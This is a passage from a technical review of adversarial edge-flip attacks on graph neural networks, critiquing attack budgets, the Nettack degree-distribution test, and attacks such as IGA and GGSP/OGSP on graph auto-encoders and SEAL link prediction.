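The last row has the same budget as Nettack's experiments in 2018. The attack succeeds so often because a node with d edges gets d + 2 new neighbours from the other class, which always outnumber the neighbours from its own class by at least two. The success rate falls when the features are more informative. In graphs where the features alone gave 99.3 per cent accuracy, the same budget changed the most likely class of only 9.1 per cent of targets. Papers in a citation graph have informative words, so the 99.4 per cent figure does not carry over to them directly, but it casts doubt on the assumption that such a budget is small.

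One objection is that Gosch and colleagues drew each node's class before its edges, so false edges change only the best guess about the class. A fraudster who befriends honest customers is still a fraudster, and the bank still loses money. I think the harm is real, but the classifier isn't to blame if it made the best guess from the edges it was given.

 

If even the best possible classifier would make the same error, the error is not evidence of a weakness specific to GNNs. This objection does not apply to molecules, because the flips produce a different molecule.

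The reference classifier also reveals the opposite error, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness, where the model keeps its prediction although the most likely class has changed. In graphs with less informative features, with a budget equal to the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3 per cent of a GCN's measured robustness to a weak attack and 11.4 per cent of its measured robustness to Nettack. A model can therefore score well on robustness partly because it gives too little weight to edges. Strong attacks ranked the models in the same order with or without the check on the right answer, but under weak attacks the check could change the order considerably.

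### The degree-distribution test

Zügner and colleagues doubted that a budget alone would keep a graph realistic, so they also required its degree distribution to stay nearly the same. In many large networks, the share of nodes with degree d roughly follows a power law, d^−α. Nettack estimates α from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum, d_min:

$$\alpha\approx 1+\frac{n}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}$$

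It does this for the original graph, for the changed graph and for both lists of degrees combined. A likelihood ratio then compares two hypotheses, that one power law produced both lists or that each list has its own:

$$\Lambda=-2\,\ell(\text{combined})+2\,\big(\ell(\text{original})+\ell(\text{changed})\big)$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood under the fitted power law. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

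This threshold is very strict. For large samples from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. At the usual significance level of 0.05, we would conclude that the distributions differ only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the level at 0.95 instead, arguing that someone looking for manipulation would be suspicious much sooner. This lowers the threshold to 0.004, which two unmanipulated samples from the same power law would exceed in 95 per cent of cases.

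But the test is strict about very little. With the standard power-law likelihood, and if n is the same before and after, Λ simplifies to

$$\Lambda=2n\,\ln\frac{(S+S')^2}{4SS'}$$

so it depends only on n and on how far the attack shifts S. Anyone implementing the test should take the likelihood from a statistics text, because the formula in the Nettack paper adds the sum of the log-degrees where a power law requires subtracting it.

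A ring of 30 nodes, each with degree 2, illustrates the problem with small graphs. The attacker can delete two opposite edges and join the loose ends to make two rings of 15, or add a single edge across the ring.

| Change | Flips | Λ | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a 30-node ring into two rings | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Add one edge across a 30-node ring | 1 | 0.121 | No |
| Add one edge across a 2,810-node ring | 1 | 0.0014 | Yes |

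The split changes the number of connected components but no degrees, so it passes perfectly. The single added edge exceeds the threshold by a factor of 30, although the same flip passes in a ring as large as Zügner and colleagues' biggest citation graph. For a given shift in S, Λ is roughly proportional to 1/n. In a small graph, the threshold therefore blocks many harmless flips but allows any rearrangement that preserves degrees.

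The chi-square approximation also needs a large sample, and 30 nodes are too few. The degrees in small molecules don't come close to following a power law, since few atoms have more than four neighbours. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have the degrees 1, 2 and 1, so Λ is zero here too. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the ends of two random edges can completely rewire even a large graph without changing its degree distribution.

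*Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020) uses the same test for link prediction, with the same threshold of 0.004. The victim model, SEAL, extracts the enclosing subgraph around a pair of nodes and uses a GNN to classify it as a link or no link. The test compares the degrees of the whole network, so it can pass even when the small subgraph that the model receives has changed a lot.

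Their definition compares the attacked graph with the original, but their pseudocode compares each candidate with the graph from the previous step, so small shifts can add up. Λ grows with the square of the shift in S, so ten flips in the same direction that each score 0.001 would score about 0.1 together. A tester should compare with the original graph at every step, as Nettack does.

### Why the target link is off limits

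Lin and colleagues forbid the attacker to edit the target link because the change would be easy to detect. As in Chen and colleagues' attack, the ban also keeps the right answer fixed. If the attacker added the link, a model that predicted it would be correct. If the target is a hidden real link, adding it would only help the model.

The edge can also reveal the label during training. SEAL learns from enclosing subgraphs around known links and known non-links. If a known link's edge stayed in its subgraph, the model could learn to check for that edge and ignore everything else. It would then fail on hidden links, whose edges are always missing. Lin and colleagues therefore remove the edge between the two target nodes from the training subgraphs, as SEAL's developers did.

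The ban has to be in the code as well as in the threat model. Lin and colleagues' faster algorithm skips the target pair when it adds single edges, but the pseudocode for their basic greedy algorithm has no such check.

If the attacker cannot change the target link itself, the right answer usually stays the same. For example, two gang members who cut their ties to shared associates are still partners. But the attacker can remove evidence of the link, and with a large enough budget, all of it.

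### Comparing budgets

The simplest budget is a fixed count, such as the one to five flips in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark of node attacks. It is easy to interpret but doesn't account for graph size. Five flips are a lot in a 13-node graph but very few in a 500-node graph.

Lin and colleagues set the budget to the link degree, because links between well-connected nodes are harder to attack. In their network of researchers, the average node has 3.45 edges, so the budget for a pair of average nodes is about seven flips. In their network of political blogs, the average is 27.36 edges and the budget is about 55 flips. Either budget is enough to delete every edge of both nodes. No model can infer a link between two isolated nodes from the structure of the graph, so a success at full budget may reveal little about the model being attacked.

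Attacks on many nodes at once often have a budget equal to a percentage of the edges. Gosch and colleagues give the example of 5 per cent of Cora's 5,278 edges, which is 263 flips. The attacker can distribute these freely and could use dozens on one node. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* that changing 2 per cent of the edges can halve the accuracy of a whole-graph classifier. That attack adds nodes to graphs of how news stories spread.

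Wan and colleagues instead limit the number of flips to a fraction r of the squared number of nodes, Δ ≤ rn², and normally set r to 0.03. Because n² counts every pair of nodes twice, this budget is about 6 per cent of the possible edges. It is a larger share of the edges the graph actually has, since most possible edges are absent.

In PROTEINS, for example, a collection of 1,113 protein graphs labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes, the average graph has 39.1 nodes and 72.8 edges. For a graph with 39 nodes, the budget is 0.03 × 39² = 45.63, or 45 whole flips. The attacker may therefore delete 62 per cent of the edges in an average graph, or add 45 false ones. The table applies the same formula to the average graph in each of the four collections.

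| Collection | Mean nodes | Mean edges | Flips allowed | Flips as a share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 13.0 | 65.9 | 5 | 8% |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 72.8 | 45 | 62% |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | 166 | 7% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 508.8 | 594.9 | 7,766 | 1,305% |

In an average REDDIT graph, the attacker could delete every edge and still have more than 7,000 flips left. The graphs in IMDB-M (film collaborations) and COLLAB (scientific collaborations) are dense, so the same formula gives a modest budget. Comparisons of robustness across these collections therefore partly reflect differences in budget.

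This affects how to interpret the success of random search on PROTEINS in the previous section. Wan and colleagues note that random search uses the full budget from the start. About 90 per cent of the pairs in a typical PROTEINS graph have no edge, so 45 random flips would add about 41 edges and delete four, leaving the graph with about 50 per cent more edges. Nobody checked whether a protein with this structure would still be an enzyme, or could exist at all.

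GRABNEL uses flips more sparingly. It first looks for a single flip that succeeds and moves on to a second only when its queries for that stage run out, so many of its successful attacks may use far fewer flips than the budget allows. Accuracy at full budget doesn't show this, so a tester should record how many flips each successful attack used, both as a count and as a share of the graph's edges.

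For whole graphs, even the number of flips can mislead. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, a work from 2026, uses *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026)

One measure of change is a distance that, for graphs without node features, matches the usual edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of edge edits that turns one graph into the other, regardless of the order in which the nodes are listed. For example, in a chain of three identical nodes, 1–2–3, replacing edge 1–2 with edge 1–3 takes two flips but produces another chain of three, so the edit distance is zero.

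### Limits from the domain

General rules about flips do not account for chemistry. Carbon forms four bonds, so a flip that gives a carbon atom a fifth neighbour produces a graph that matches no ordinary molecule and has no right label. Deleting a bond can split a molecule in two, and it is then unclear which piece should have the label. A valence check prevents the first error but does not guarantee that the label stays the same. For example, flips can turn ethanol into dimethyl ether, a different compound that satisfies every valence rule once a hydrogen moves from the oxygen to a carbon.

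Another common limit is to allow only rewiring, in which the attacker moves one end of an existing edge. Wan and colleagues tested a version that replaces an edge between u and v with one between u and w, where w must be within two steps of u. This keeps the number of edges and the degree of u the same, and it reduced GRABNEL's success only slightly. Rewiring can still change the correct label, since one such move turns ethanol into dimethyl ether. Each rewiring equals two edge flips, which matters when comparing it with an attack that counts flips.

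Flipping edges makes little sense in graphs where the edges have weights. Wan and colleagues also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that receives each image as a graph of about 75 patches, with the distances between patches as edge weights. Their attacker swaps two of these weights, which keeps the set of weights intact. But the resulting distances generally don't match any arrangement of patches on a flat image, so the attack tests the model on graphs that its own image-processing step could not produce.

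The most realistic limits are based on what an attacker could do. In Wan and colleagues' attack on a detector of false rumours, each graph shows the accounts that spread one story on Twitter. The attacker cannot change existing accounts or posts and may only add accounts, up to 5 per cent of the number already there. Each new account may have no more connections than the average existing one and is given plausible features, such as the lowest age and follower count in the graph.

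Adding accounts does not change whether a story is true, so the right answer stays the same. But a budget of 5 per cent allows less than one new account in any graph with fewer than 20 accounts, and the smallest graphs in the data have five. The results for small graphs therefore depend on how the tester rounds.

### Substitutes for checking the label

Recent work has mostly looked for measurable substitutes for an unchanged label. *AHSG* (2024) argues that an attack should preserve the main meaning of the data, and criticises earlier attacks for considering only a model's input and output. Its method limits how far the attack changes the model's hidden vectors, on the assumption that these contain the graph's meaning. But the vectors come from a trained model, which may not respond to the right features, so two molecules with different functions could have nearly identical vectors.

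*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) describes an attack that changes both the text and the edges of graphs whose nodes contain text. To guarantee stealth, it gives a mathematical bound on how much the attack can change homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. The bound is small because the edge and text budgets are small, so it adds little evidence beyond those budgets that the right label is unchanged. It is also of limited use for whole graphs, since a molecule's function can change while its homophily stays the same.

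Often the only condition on an attack is that it stay within the budget. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) defines an attack as a search for the graph within the budget that most increases the loss, and does not also require the right answer to stay the same. Under that definition, the two edge flips that turn ethanol into dimethyl ether would count as an attack even on a model that classified both molecules correctly.

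## Changing the prediction for one chosen link

A GNN can predict a link by comparing two node vectors, as a graph auto-encoder does, or by classifying the subgraph around the two nodes, as SEAL does. Attacking the auto-encoder is much like attacking a node classifier, except that there are two nodes to disturb instead of one. Attacking SEAL involves the same difficulties as attacking a graph classifier, even though the attack starts from a single large network.

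### The graph auto-encoder

Kipf and Welling (2016) built the model around their own GCN in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. The GCN computes the node vectors, and a decoder uses the sigmoid function to turn the dot product t of two node vectors into a score, p = 1/(1 + e^−t). The decoder has no weights, so the directions and lengths of the node vectors must encode everything the model learns about links.

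A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The score is therefore above 0.5 when the angle is under 90 degrees and below 0.5 when it is over 90 degrees, whatever the lengths. Length affects how far the score is from 0.5. If z_u·z_v is 0.5, the score is 0.62, and doubling the length of both vectors raises it to 0.88. *Exploring Variational Graph Autoencoders for Distribution Grid Data Generation* (2025), which lists this decoder as the default in the PyTorch Geometric software library, wrongly calls the dot product a cosine similarity that does not depend on length. To make the model predict "no link", an attacker has to turn the vectors more than 90 degrees apart, but to move a pair down a ranking he can also shorten them.

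Kipf and Welling hid 15 per cent of the links in each of three citation graphs and trained the model to reproduce the remaining links. They used a third of the hidden links for tuning and the rest for testing. On Cora, the AUC was 0.91 with the papers' words as features and 0.84 without features. On PubMed, it was 0.96 with features and 0.82 without. The version without features replaces X with the identity matrix, which gives every node its own row of learned weights.

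### The iterative gradient attack

Chen and colleagues attack the auto-encoder with what they call the iterative gradient attack, or IGA. The auto-encoder trains on a loss summed over many pairs of nodes. IGA uses the same cross-entropy for the target link alone, so its gradient ranks edge flips by their effect on that one score. For a real link, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}=-w(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial A_{ij}}\cdot z_v+z_u\cdot\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial A_{ij}}\right)$$

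The factor w(1 − p) is the same for every pair (i, j) and does not affect the ranking. The bracket has one term for each end of the target link.

The attack then runs as follows.

1. Train the auto-encoder on the visible graph.
2. Compute the loss for the target link and differentiate it with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. Average the entries for (i, j) and (j, i), because the graph is undirected and one flip changes both.
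4. Rank the pairs by the size of the gradient. A positive gradient favours adding an edge and a negative one favours deleting it.
5. Skip the impossible edits, which are positive pairs that already have an edge and negative pairs that have none.
6. Flip the best remaining candidate, recompute the gradient on the changed graph, and continue until the budget runs out.

Recomputing is especially important for links, because two flips that work separately can cancel each other out. An example is a one-layer GCN with scalar features, W = 1 and no nonlinearity. The target nodes u and v and their one shared neighbour, a, all have the feature 1. A fourth node, b, has the feature −3 and no edges.

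| Edges added | z_u | z_v | Dot product | Score for link u–v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| u–b | −0.56 | 0.91 | −0.51 | 0.38 |
| u–b and v–b | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

On the clean graph, u–b and v–b have equal gradients, larger than those of all other candidates. Adding either edge alone hides the link. Adding both makes z_u and z_v negative, so their product is positive and the model predicts the link again. If the attacker recomputes the gradient after adding u–b, the gradient for v–b has changed sign, so the attacker skips v–b. The attacker also skips u–a, because its gradient on the clean graph is slightly positive, which favours adding an edge that already exists.

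Even with recomputing, an attack that always uses its whole budget can end with a less damaging graph than one it found earlier. A tester should check the score after every flip and keep the most damaging graph.

Chen and colleagues tried to hide real links in three networks, with the budget set to the link degree. NS connects network scientists who have coauthored papers, Yeast connects proteins that interact, and the third is a Facebook friendship network. The table shows the success rates against the auto-encoder.

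| Network | Any pair may change | Only pairs at one end of the target link |
|---|---|---|
| NS | 56.20% | 23.72% |
| Yeast | 69.52% | 32.19% |
| Facebook | 52.84% | 22.74% |

The rates in the middle column are lower than one might expect from a budget that allows deleting every edge of both nodes. Part of the reason may be that NS and Yeast have no node features, so an auto-encoder for these networks learns a row of weights for each node. Isolating u cuts off all its messages but doesn't change that row, which still reflects the neighbours u had during training. Retraining the model on the changed graph removes this protection, so a tester should say whether the auto-encoder kept its old weights, and preferably report both results.

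It is hard to guess how these rates would change on a graph with informative features. Edge flips cannot remove the evidence in a paper's words, and Kipf and Welling's results suggest that the words carry a lot of the information about links. But such a graph also gives the attacker many nodes with very different features to connect to the target.

### Whether to edit around one end

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, editing only around one end of the target link, rather than anywhere, cuts the success rate against the auto-encoder by more than half in all three networks. They nevertheless claim that the restricted attack works better. That is true only for some other predictors, such as DeepWalk and node2vec on NS. Both learn node vectors from random walks through the graph.

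With the same budget, an attacker who may change any pair can make every change open to a one-end attacker, so if both search perfectly, the unrestricted attacker can't do worse. Where the restricted attack wins, the unrestricted search must therefore have missed better changes. This could happen with DeepWalk and node2vec because IGA chooses every flip by its effect on the auto-encoder. Some distant flips may work only because they change how a GCN weights messages by degree, which has no direct counterpart in random walks. Deleting an edge at u, by contrast, alters every walk that might have used it. The restriction would then help by excluding flips that are unlikely to transfer.

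There is no such mismatch when the attack targets the auto-encoder itself, and the gradient formula suggests why editing at only one end of the link is not enough. An attacker who edits only at u can turn z_u freely but affects z_v only if the neighbourhoods of u and v overlap or the new edges make them overlap, so the attacker has to change the prediction almost entirely by turning z_u.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GraphAttacker*, tested a different restriction, allowing edits only at the two ends of the target link. Their attack trains a neural network to generate altered graphs near the target, while two other networks push it toward graphs that look normal and fool the victim. For links, edits anywhere nearby usually worked better than edits at the two ends, the opposite of their result for nodes. They suspect that edges added at the ends cannot easily mask the influence of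 the other edges around the target, whereas a wider attack can also change those edges' features. A tester who saves time by trying only pairs at the two ends should therefore rerun at least some targets with a wider search.

The one-end attack can still be the right one to test, since it is often the only one a real person could carry out. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, studied someone who rewires her own neighbourhood to hide a sensitive relationship. They proved that finding the best rewiring is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as networks grow, and they used heuristics instead. They call looking for the optimum futile, which is more than the proof shows. For example, someone with ten friends who only deletes friendships has 1,024 sets to try. The number of options becomes large when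 she can also add friends.

### Results against DeepWalk and node2vec

*GraphAttacker* also reports how well IGA's changes work against DeepWalk and node2vec, and compares them with the DICE heuristic, which does not use a model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Network | Auto-encoder, IGA | Auto-encoder, DICE | DeepWalk, IGA | DeepWalk, DICE | node2vec, IGA | node2vec, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
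| Cora | 61.4 | 4.6 | 92.7 | 61.9 | 92.6 | 58.7 |
| NS | 56.2 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 49.8 | 71.4 | 44.4 |
| Yeast | 69.5 | 5.0 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 95.5 | 76.7 |
| Facebook | 55.8 | 1.3 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 89.5 |

The changes IGA finds using the auto-encoder succeed more often against other models than against the auto-encoder itself. Much of this success seems to come from the fragility of those models rather than from unusually good transfer, because DICE also does far better against DeepWalk and node2vec than against the auto-encoder. On Facebook, DICE comes within three points of IGA against DeepWalk without using gradients, so gradients give an attacker almost no advantage there.

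Retraining could account for some of that fragility. DeepWalk and node2vec must relearn their vectors whenever the graph changes, and both start from random walks, so the prediction for a borderline link can change without an attack. A control for this is to retrain on the clean graph with a different random seed and count how many target predictions change.

The IGA results for NS and Yeast match the 2018 figures to the second decimal, and both papers have the same lead author, so the 2021 numbers are probably not an independent replication. *GraphAttacker*'s own method hardly improves on IGA's results. On NS it reaches 56.25 per cent against the auto-encoder, compared with IGA's 56.20, and changes 21 edges on average, compared with eight for IGA. Its advantage is clearer in transfer, where it raises the success rate against DeepWalk on NS from 76.8 to 96.5 per cent.

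Later papers adapt the approach. *IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses iterated gradients to attack models that predict the weight of a link, and *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) moves the attack to the training graph.

### How SEAL classifies the surroundings of a link

*Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang and Chen, 2018) introduced SEAL, a method that learns its rule for predicting links from the network itself. Older methods use a fixed rule, such as counting the neighbours that two nodes share, and each rule suits some networks and fails on others. For example, two people with many friends in common often know each other, but two proteins with many partners in common are less likely to interact.

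For a pair of nodes x and y, the enclosing subgraph contains all nodes within h steps of either one and every edge among them. SEAL labels each node by its position relative to x and y. The subgraph then goes to a GNN, an ordinary graph classifier whose pooling step, SortPooling, sorts the node vectors by one of their values and keeps a fixed number. To train it, Zhang and Chen sample known links and unconnected pairs, so one large network supplies thousands of small labelled graphs.

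They use only h = 1 or h = 2, which may seem too small for scores that depend on the whole network. The Katz index, for example, counts all walks between x and y and multiplies the count for length l by β^l, where β is a small number. Zhang and Chen show that a small subgraph captures nearly all of it. Every walk between x and y of length 2h + 1 or less stays inside the subgraph, because a node outside it is at least h + 1 steps from both ends, and a detour through such a node takes at least 2h + 2 steps. If no node has more than d edges, the number of walks of length l is at most d^l, so the walks that leave the subgraph contribute at most

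$$\sum_{l=2h+2}^{\infty}(\beta d)^l=\frac{(\beta d)^{2h+2}}{1-\beta d}$$

provided that βd is below 1. With β = 0.0005, d = 100 and h = 2, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A single shared neighbour contributes β², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is fifteen times as much.

Distant edits therefore have little effect on many link predictors, and they have no effect on SEAL if they leave the enclosing subgraph unchanged. Unlike a GCN that runs on the whole graph, SEAL's GNN computes degrees from the extracted subgraph, so edges just outside it do not affect the aggregation weights. Distant edits can still affect a version of SEAL that adds node2vec vectors to the node features, because those vectors are computed from the whole network.

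On clean data from the four networks that Lin and colleagues later attacked, SEAL's AUC was 3.7 to 7.8 points (out of 100) higher than that of the variational auto-encoder, a version of Kipf and Welling's model that gives each node a probability distribution instead of a single vector. *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* (2024) lists half a dozen successors to SEAL that also classify subgraphs, including one that replaces SortPooling with a simple average. Another turns the enclosing subgraph into a line graph, in which every edge becomes a node, which makes link prediction a node-classification task again.

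### Why one edge flip changes the node labels

A GNN that received an unlabelled subgraph would have no way to tell which two nodes the question is about. Zhang and Chen therefore give x and y the label 1 and label every other node i by its distances to them, d_x and d_y:

$$f(i)=1+\min(d_x,d_y)+q\,(q+r-1)$$

Here q and r are the quotient and remainder when d_x + d_y is divided by 2. A shared neighbour is at distance 1 from both target nodes and gets the label 2. Distances of 1 and 2 give 3, distances of 2 and 2 give 5, and a node with no path to one or both target nodes gets 0. When measuring the distance to one target node, SEAL temporarily removes the other so that no path runs through it. The labels enter X as categories, with one column for each label.

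Suppose the subgraph has the edges x–a, a–y, a–b, b–y and a–c, and the attacker deletes a–y.

| Node | Distances to x and y before | Label before | Distances after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| b | 2, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| c | 2, 2 | 5 | 2, 3 | 7 |

One deletion changes two labels, including that of c, which does not touch the deleted edge. Lin and colleagues call A and X coupled variables for this reason and conclude that gradient methods do not apply. The model's output depends on A directly and also through X. An attacker who differentiates with respect to A while holding X fixed measures only the direct part. The indirect part has no useful derivative, because shortest distances jump between whole numbers as edges are added or removed. Extracting the subgraph adds another jump, because a new edge can bring in new nodes and make the matrix larger.

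This rules out the plain gradient method, but gradients may still be useful. An attacker could use the incomplete gradient to shortlist flips, then test each one by making the flip, extracting the subgraph again, recomputing the labels and calculating the true score. Lin and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how much their searches improve on an approximation that needs less computation.

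### Two greedy searches

Both of Lin and colleagues' searches score candidates by running all of SEAL. At each step, the attacker tries every candidate flip, extracts the new subgraph, relabels it and computes how far the wrong answer's score exceeds the right one's. The attacker keeps the best flip and stops when the prediction changes or the budget, equal to the link degree, runs out. Every candidate must also pass the degree-distribution test. The attacker is white-box and knows the whole network.

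The searches differ in which flips they test. GGSP (greedy graph structure perturbation) tests flips between a node within h − 1 steps of x or y and any node the attacker controls. This covers every flip that changes which nodes are in the enclosing subgraph, but it omits edges between two of the outermost nodes. With h = 1, for instance, GGSP never tests an edge between two neighbours of x, although that edge lies inside the subgraph. Lin and colleagues' argument that only the flips GGSP tests can change the subgraph is therefore not quite right. An implementation that included the omitted pairs might do better.

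OGSP (optimised graph structure perturbation) relies on the rule of thumb that nodes with more shared neighbours are more likely to be linked. To hide a link, it deletes edges among the nodes within h steps of both ends. To fake one, it connects nodes near one end to the other end, or connects a node from outside the subgraph to both sides. For h = 1, the pseudocode taken literally hides a link by deleting edges between two shared neighbours, which would leave both of them as shared neighbours. An implementation has to delete edges at x or y, the ends of the link, instead.

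Lin and colleagues tested both searches on four networks: USAir (US airports and flights), NS, the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and PB (political blogs). In each of five runs, they randomly drew 10 real and 10 absent links from those that SEAL had classified correctly. The last column of the table gives results for an attacker who controls a random quarter of the nodes.

| Network | GGSP | OGSP | GGSP with 25% of nodes |
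|---|---|---|---|
| USAir | 96.3% | 98% | 66.3% |
| NS | 100% | 79% | 97.5% |
| *C. elegans* | 87.5% | 82% | 72.5% |
| PB | 82.5% | 78% | 69.9% |

OGSP was up to about ten times faster. Each success rate comes from about 100 attacks, so the five-point gaps on *C. elegans* and PB could easily be due to chance. The drop on NS is too large to attribute to chance and suggests that the rule of thumb misses some useful flips. In one NS attack, adding a single edge made SEAL predict a link that did not exist.

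These rates are higher than IGA's, but they do not show that SEAL is easier to fool than an auto-encoder. Half of Lin and colleagues' targets were absent links that the attacker had to fake, while IGA only hid real ones. GGSP also checked the true effect of every candidate on the victim, whereas IGA relied on gradients. Lin and colleagues did not include a random baseline to show how often random edits near the target succeed, which matters with budgets this large.

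### Limited control and well-connected links

The experiments come closest to a realistic attacker when he controls only a quarter of the nodes. Compared with control of all the nodes, this limit weakened the attack by between 2.5 points on NS and 30 points on USAir. In a sparse network like NS, a target has few shared neighbours and a couple of well-placed edges can outweigh them, so the attacker can usually find a useful change among the nodes he controls.

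Lin and colleagues describe this as success with "very limited knowledge" of the network, but they limited only the attacker's control. He could still see every edge and run SEAL as often as he liked. He also controlled a quarter of the nodes, which is a lot. About 400 researchers in NS, or about 300 blogs in PB, would have to be willing to change their connections for one link. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* recommends asking of every attack whether a real adversary could rewrite arbitrary edges. For a criminal hiding one associate, a more informative test would let him change only his own edges and those of a few accomplices, chosen near the target rather than at random.

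GGSP succeeded much less often on links with a high degree. On USAir, with the attacker controlling a quarter of the nodes, it changed the prediction for 91 per cent of links with a degree below 30, 65 per cent of those with a degree between about 30 and 90, and 44 per cent of those at 90 or above. The best-connected links withstood the attack more often even though the budget rises with the degree, which allowed the attacker at least 90 flips. An attacker who controls a random quarter of the airports can delete only about a quarter of the edges at a busy pair, and the remaining routes may still be enough evidence for the link. A single success rate hides this difference and depends on how many hubs are among the targets.

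### Transfer to scores based on shared neighbours

Many of the older link predictors are simple enough to work out by hand how an attack on one model carries over to another. Resource allocation gives each shared neighbour a weight of one divided by its degree, on the idea that a person with few contacts says more about a connection than one who knows everybody. If x and y share three neighbours with the degrees 2, 5 and 10, the score is

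$$\tfrac12+\tfrac15+\tfrac1{10}=0.8$$

Deleting the edge between x and the first of these neighbours leaves a score of 0.3. Suppose also that x has ten edges in total and y has eight. The table shows how four scores change as the attacker deletes x's edges to the shared neighbours, starting with the neighbour of degree 2.

| Score | Before | After one cut | After three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 3 | 2 | 0 |
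| Jaccard (shared neighbours as a share of all neighbours) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Resource allocation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Preferential attachment (product of the two degrees) | 80 | 72 | 56 |

A GCN weights shared neighbours in nearly the same way as resource allocation. In the two-layer linear model, the weight of y's features in x's output is the entry of Â² for x and y. If no edge joins them, this is

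$$(\hat A^2)_{xy}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_x+1)(d_y+1)}}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{d_a+1}$$

where the sum runs over the shared neighbours and d is a node's degree. Apart from the added ones and the factor in front, the sum is the resource-allocation score. In the example, the first cut lowers the entry from 0.059 to 0.027. So when an attacker separates two nodes in an auto-encoder by removing their shared neighbours, he lowers the older scores too, without ever having computed them.

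IGA's changes succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of cases against common-neighbour scores, but the attack had a generous budget. Each shared neighbour adds two edges to the link degree, one at each end of the link, and deleting either edge is enough to stop it being shared. A budget equal to the link degree is therefore always at least twice the number of deletions needed to bring the common-neighbour count to zero.

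Lin and colleagues measured transfer by AUC. They used OGSP to change the graphs, targeting a version of SEAL that used only the structural labels, then computed other scores on the changed graphs. The table shows the AUC before and after the changes.

| Network | Common neighbours | Resource allocation | Katz | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAir | 0.926 → 0.139 | 0.947 → 0.246 | 0.910 → 0.780 | 0.843 → 0.827 |
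| NS | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.631 → 0.178 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.834 → 0.263 | 0.853 → 0.152 | 0.849 → 0.300 | 0.745 → 0.703 |
| PB | 0.908 → 0.564 | 0.916 → 0.400 | 0.919 → 0.590 | 0.899 → 0.881 |

An AUC near zero is worse than guessing. Nearly all the absent links now score above nearly all the real ones, because the attacker makes real links look absent and absent links look real. The AUCs before and after the attack were probably measured on different links. If the targets are links that SEAL classified correctly, its clean AUC on them is 1, yet the clean value for SEAL on USAir is 0.967. The sizes of the drops are therefore only approximate.

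The strong transfer to neighbour-based scores is also partly to be expected, because OGSP chooses candidates that add or remove the shared neighbours these scores depend on. GGSP does not choose candidates this way, so its flips would have been a better test of whether SEAL relies on the same evidence as the older scores. Lin and colleagues did not report that comparison, nor did they test transfer to an auto-encoder. Katz held up fairly well on USAir, perhaps because busy airports are also connected by many longer routes, which remain when a few shared neighbours are removed.

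Lin and colleagues say that the attack fails to transfer to preferential attachment, and suggest this is because the score depends only on the degrees of the two nodes, not on who their neighbours are. This explanation fits three of the networks. It also fits the worked example, where the first cut lowers the resource-allocation score by more than 60 per cent but the product of degrees by only 10 per cent. But it doesn't fit NS, where the AUC of preferential attachment fell from 0.631 to 0.178.

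The low degrees in NS are a likely explanation. Its average node has between three and four edges. If x has three edges and y has four, deleting one at x lowers the product of their degrees by a third, from 12 to 8. In PB, where the average node has about 27 edges, one deletion lowers a typical product by less than 4 per cent. Adding edges at the ends of an absent link raises its product in the same way, so absent links can rank above real ones. The degree-distribution test, which covers the whole network, does not prevent this. Preferential attachment is therefore not reliably robust to the attack on a sparse network.

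## Attacking sets of links, ranked suggestions, link weights and future links

IGA and the attacks on SEAL each try to reverse one yes-or-no prediction. Many link predictors have other outputs, such as a list of suggested contacts or an estimate of how many messages two people will exchange, and an attacker may want to hide twenty links instead of one. The attacker can still make much the same kinds of edits but has to define success differently, and the best edits depend on that definition.

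### Hiding several links at once

A gang that wants to stay hidden has to conceal every tie between its members. Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, consider an analyst who has observed part of a network and scores the remaining pairs by a similarity measure, such as the number of shared neighbours. The attacker can delete up to k observed edges, for example by keeping those contacts out of sight, and wants to minimise

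$$\sum_{(u,v)\in H} w_{uv}\,\mathrm{Sim}(u,v)$$

where H is the set of target links and w_uv is the importance of hiding each one. The formula has no threshold, so lowering a score counts even if the analyst would have overlooked that link anyway.

One deletion can lower the scores of several target links, which makes the problem hard. Suppose an outsider knows every member of a group and is the only acquaintance that any two members share. Deleting the outsider's edge to one member reduces the common-neighbour count to zero for all of that member's target links. To hide every target link with k deletions, the attacker must find k members such that each target link includes at least one of them. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Zhou and colleagues use this construction to prove that attacking local similarity measures is NP-hard in general.

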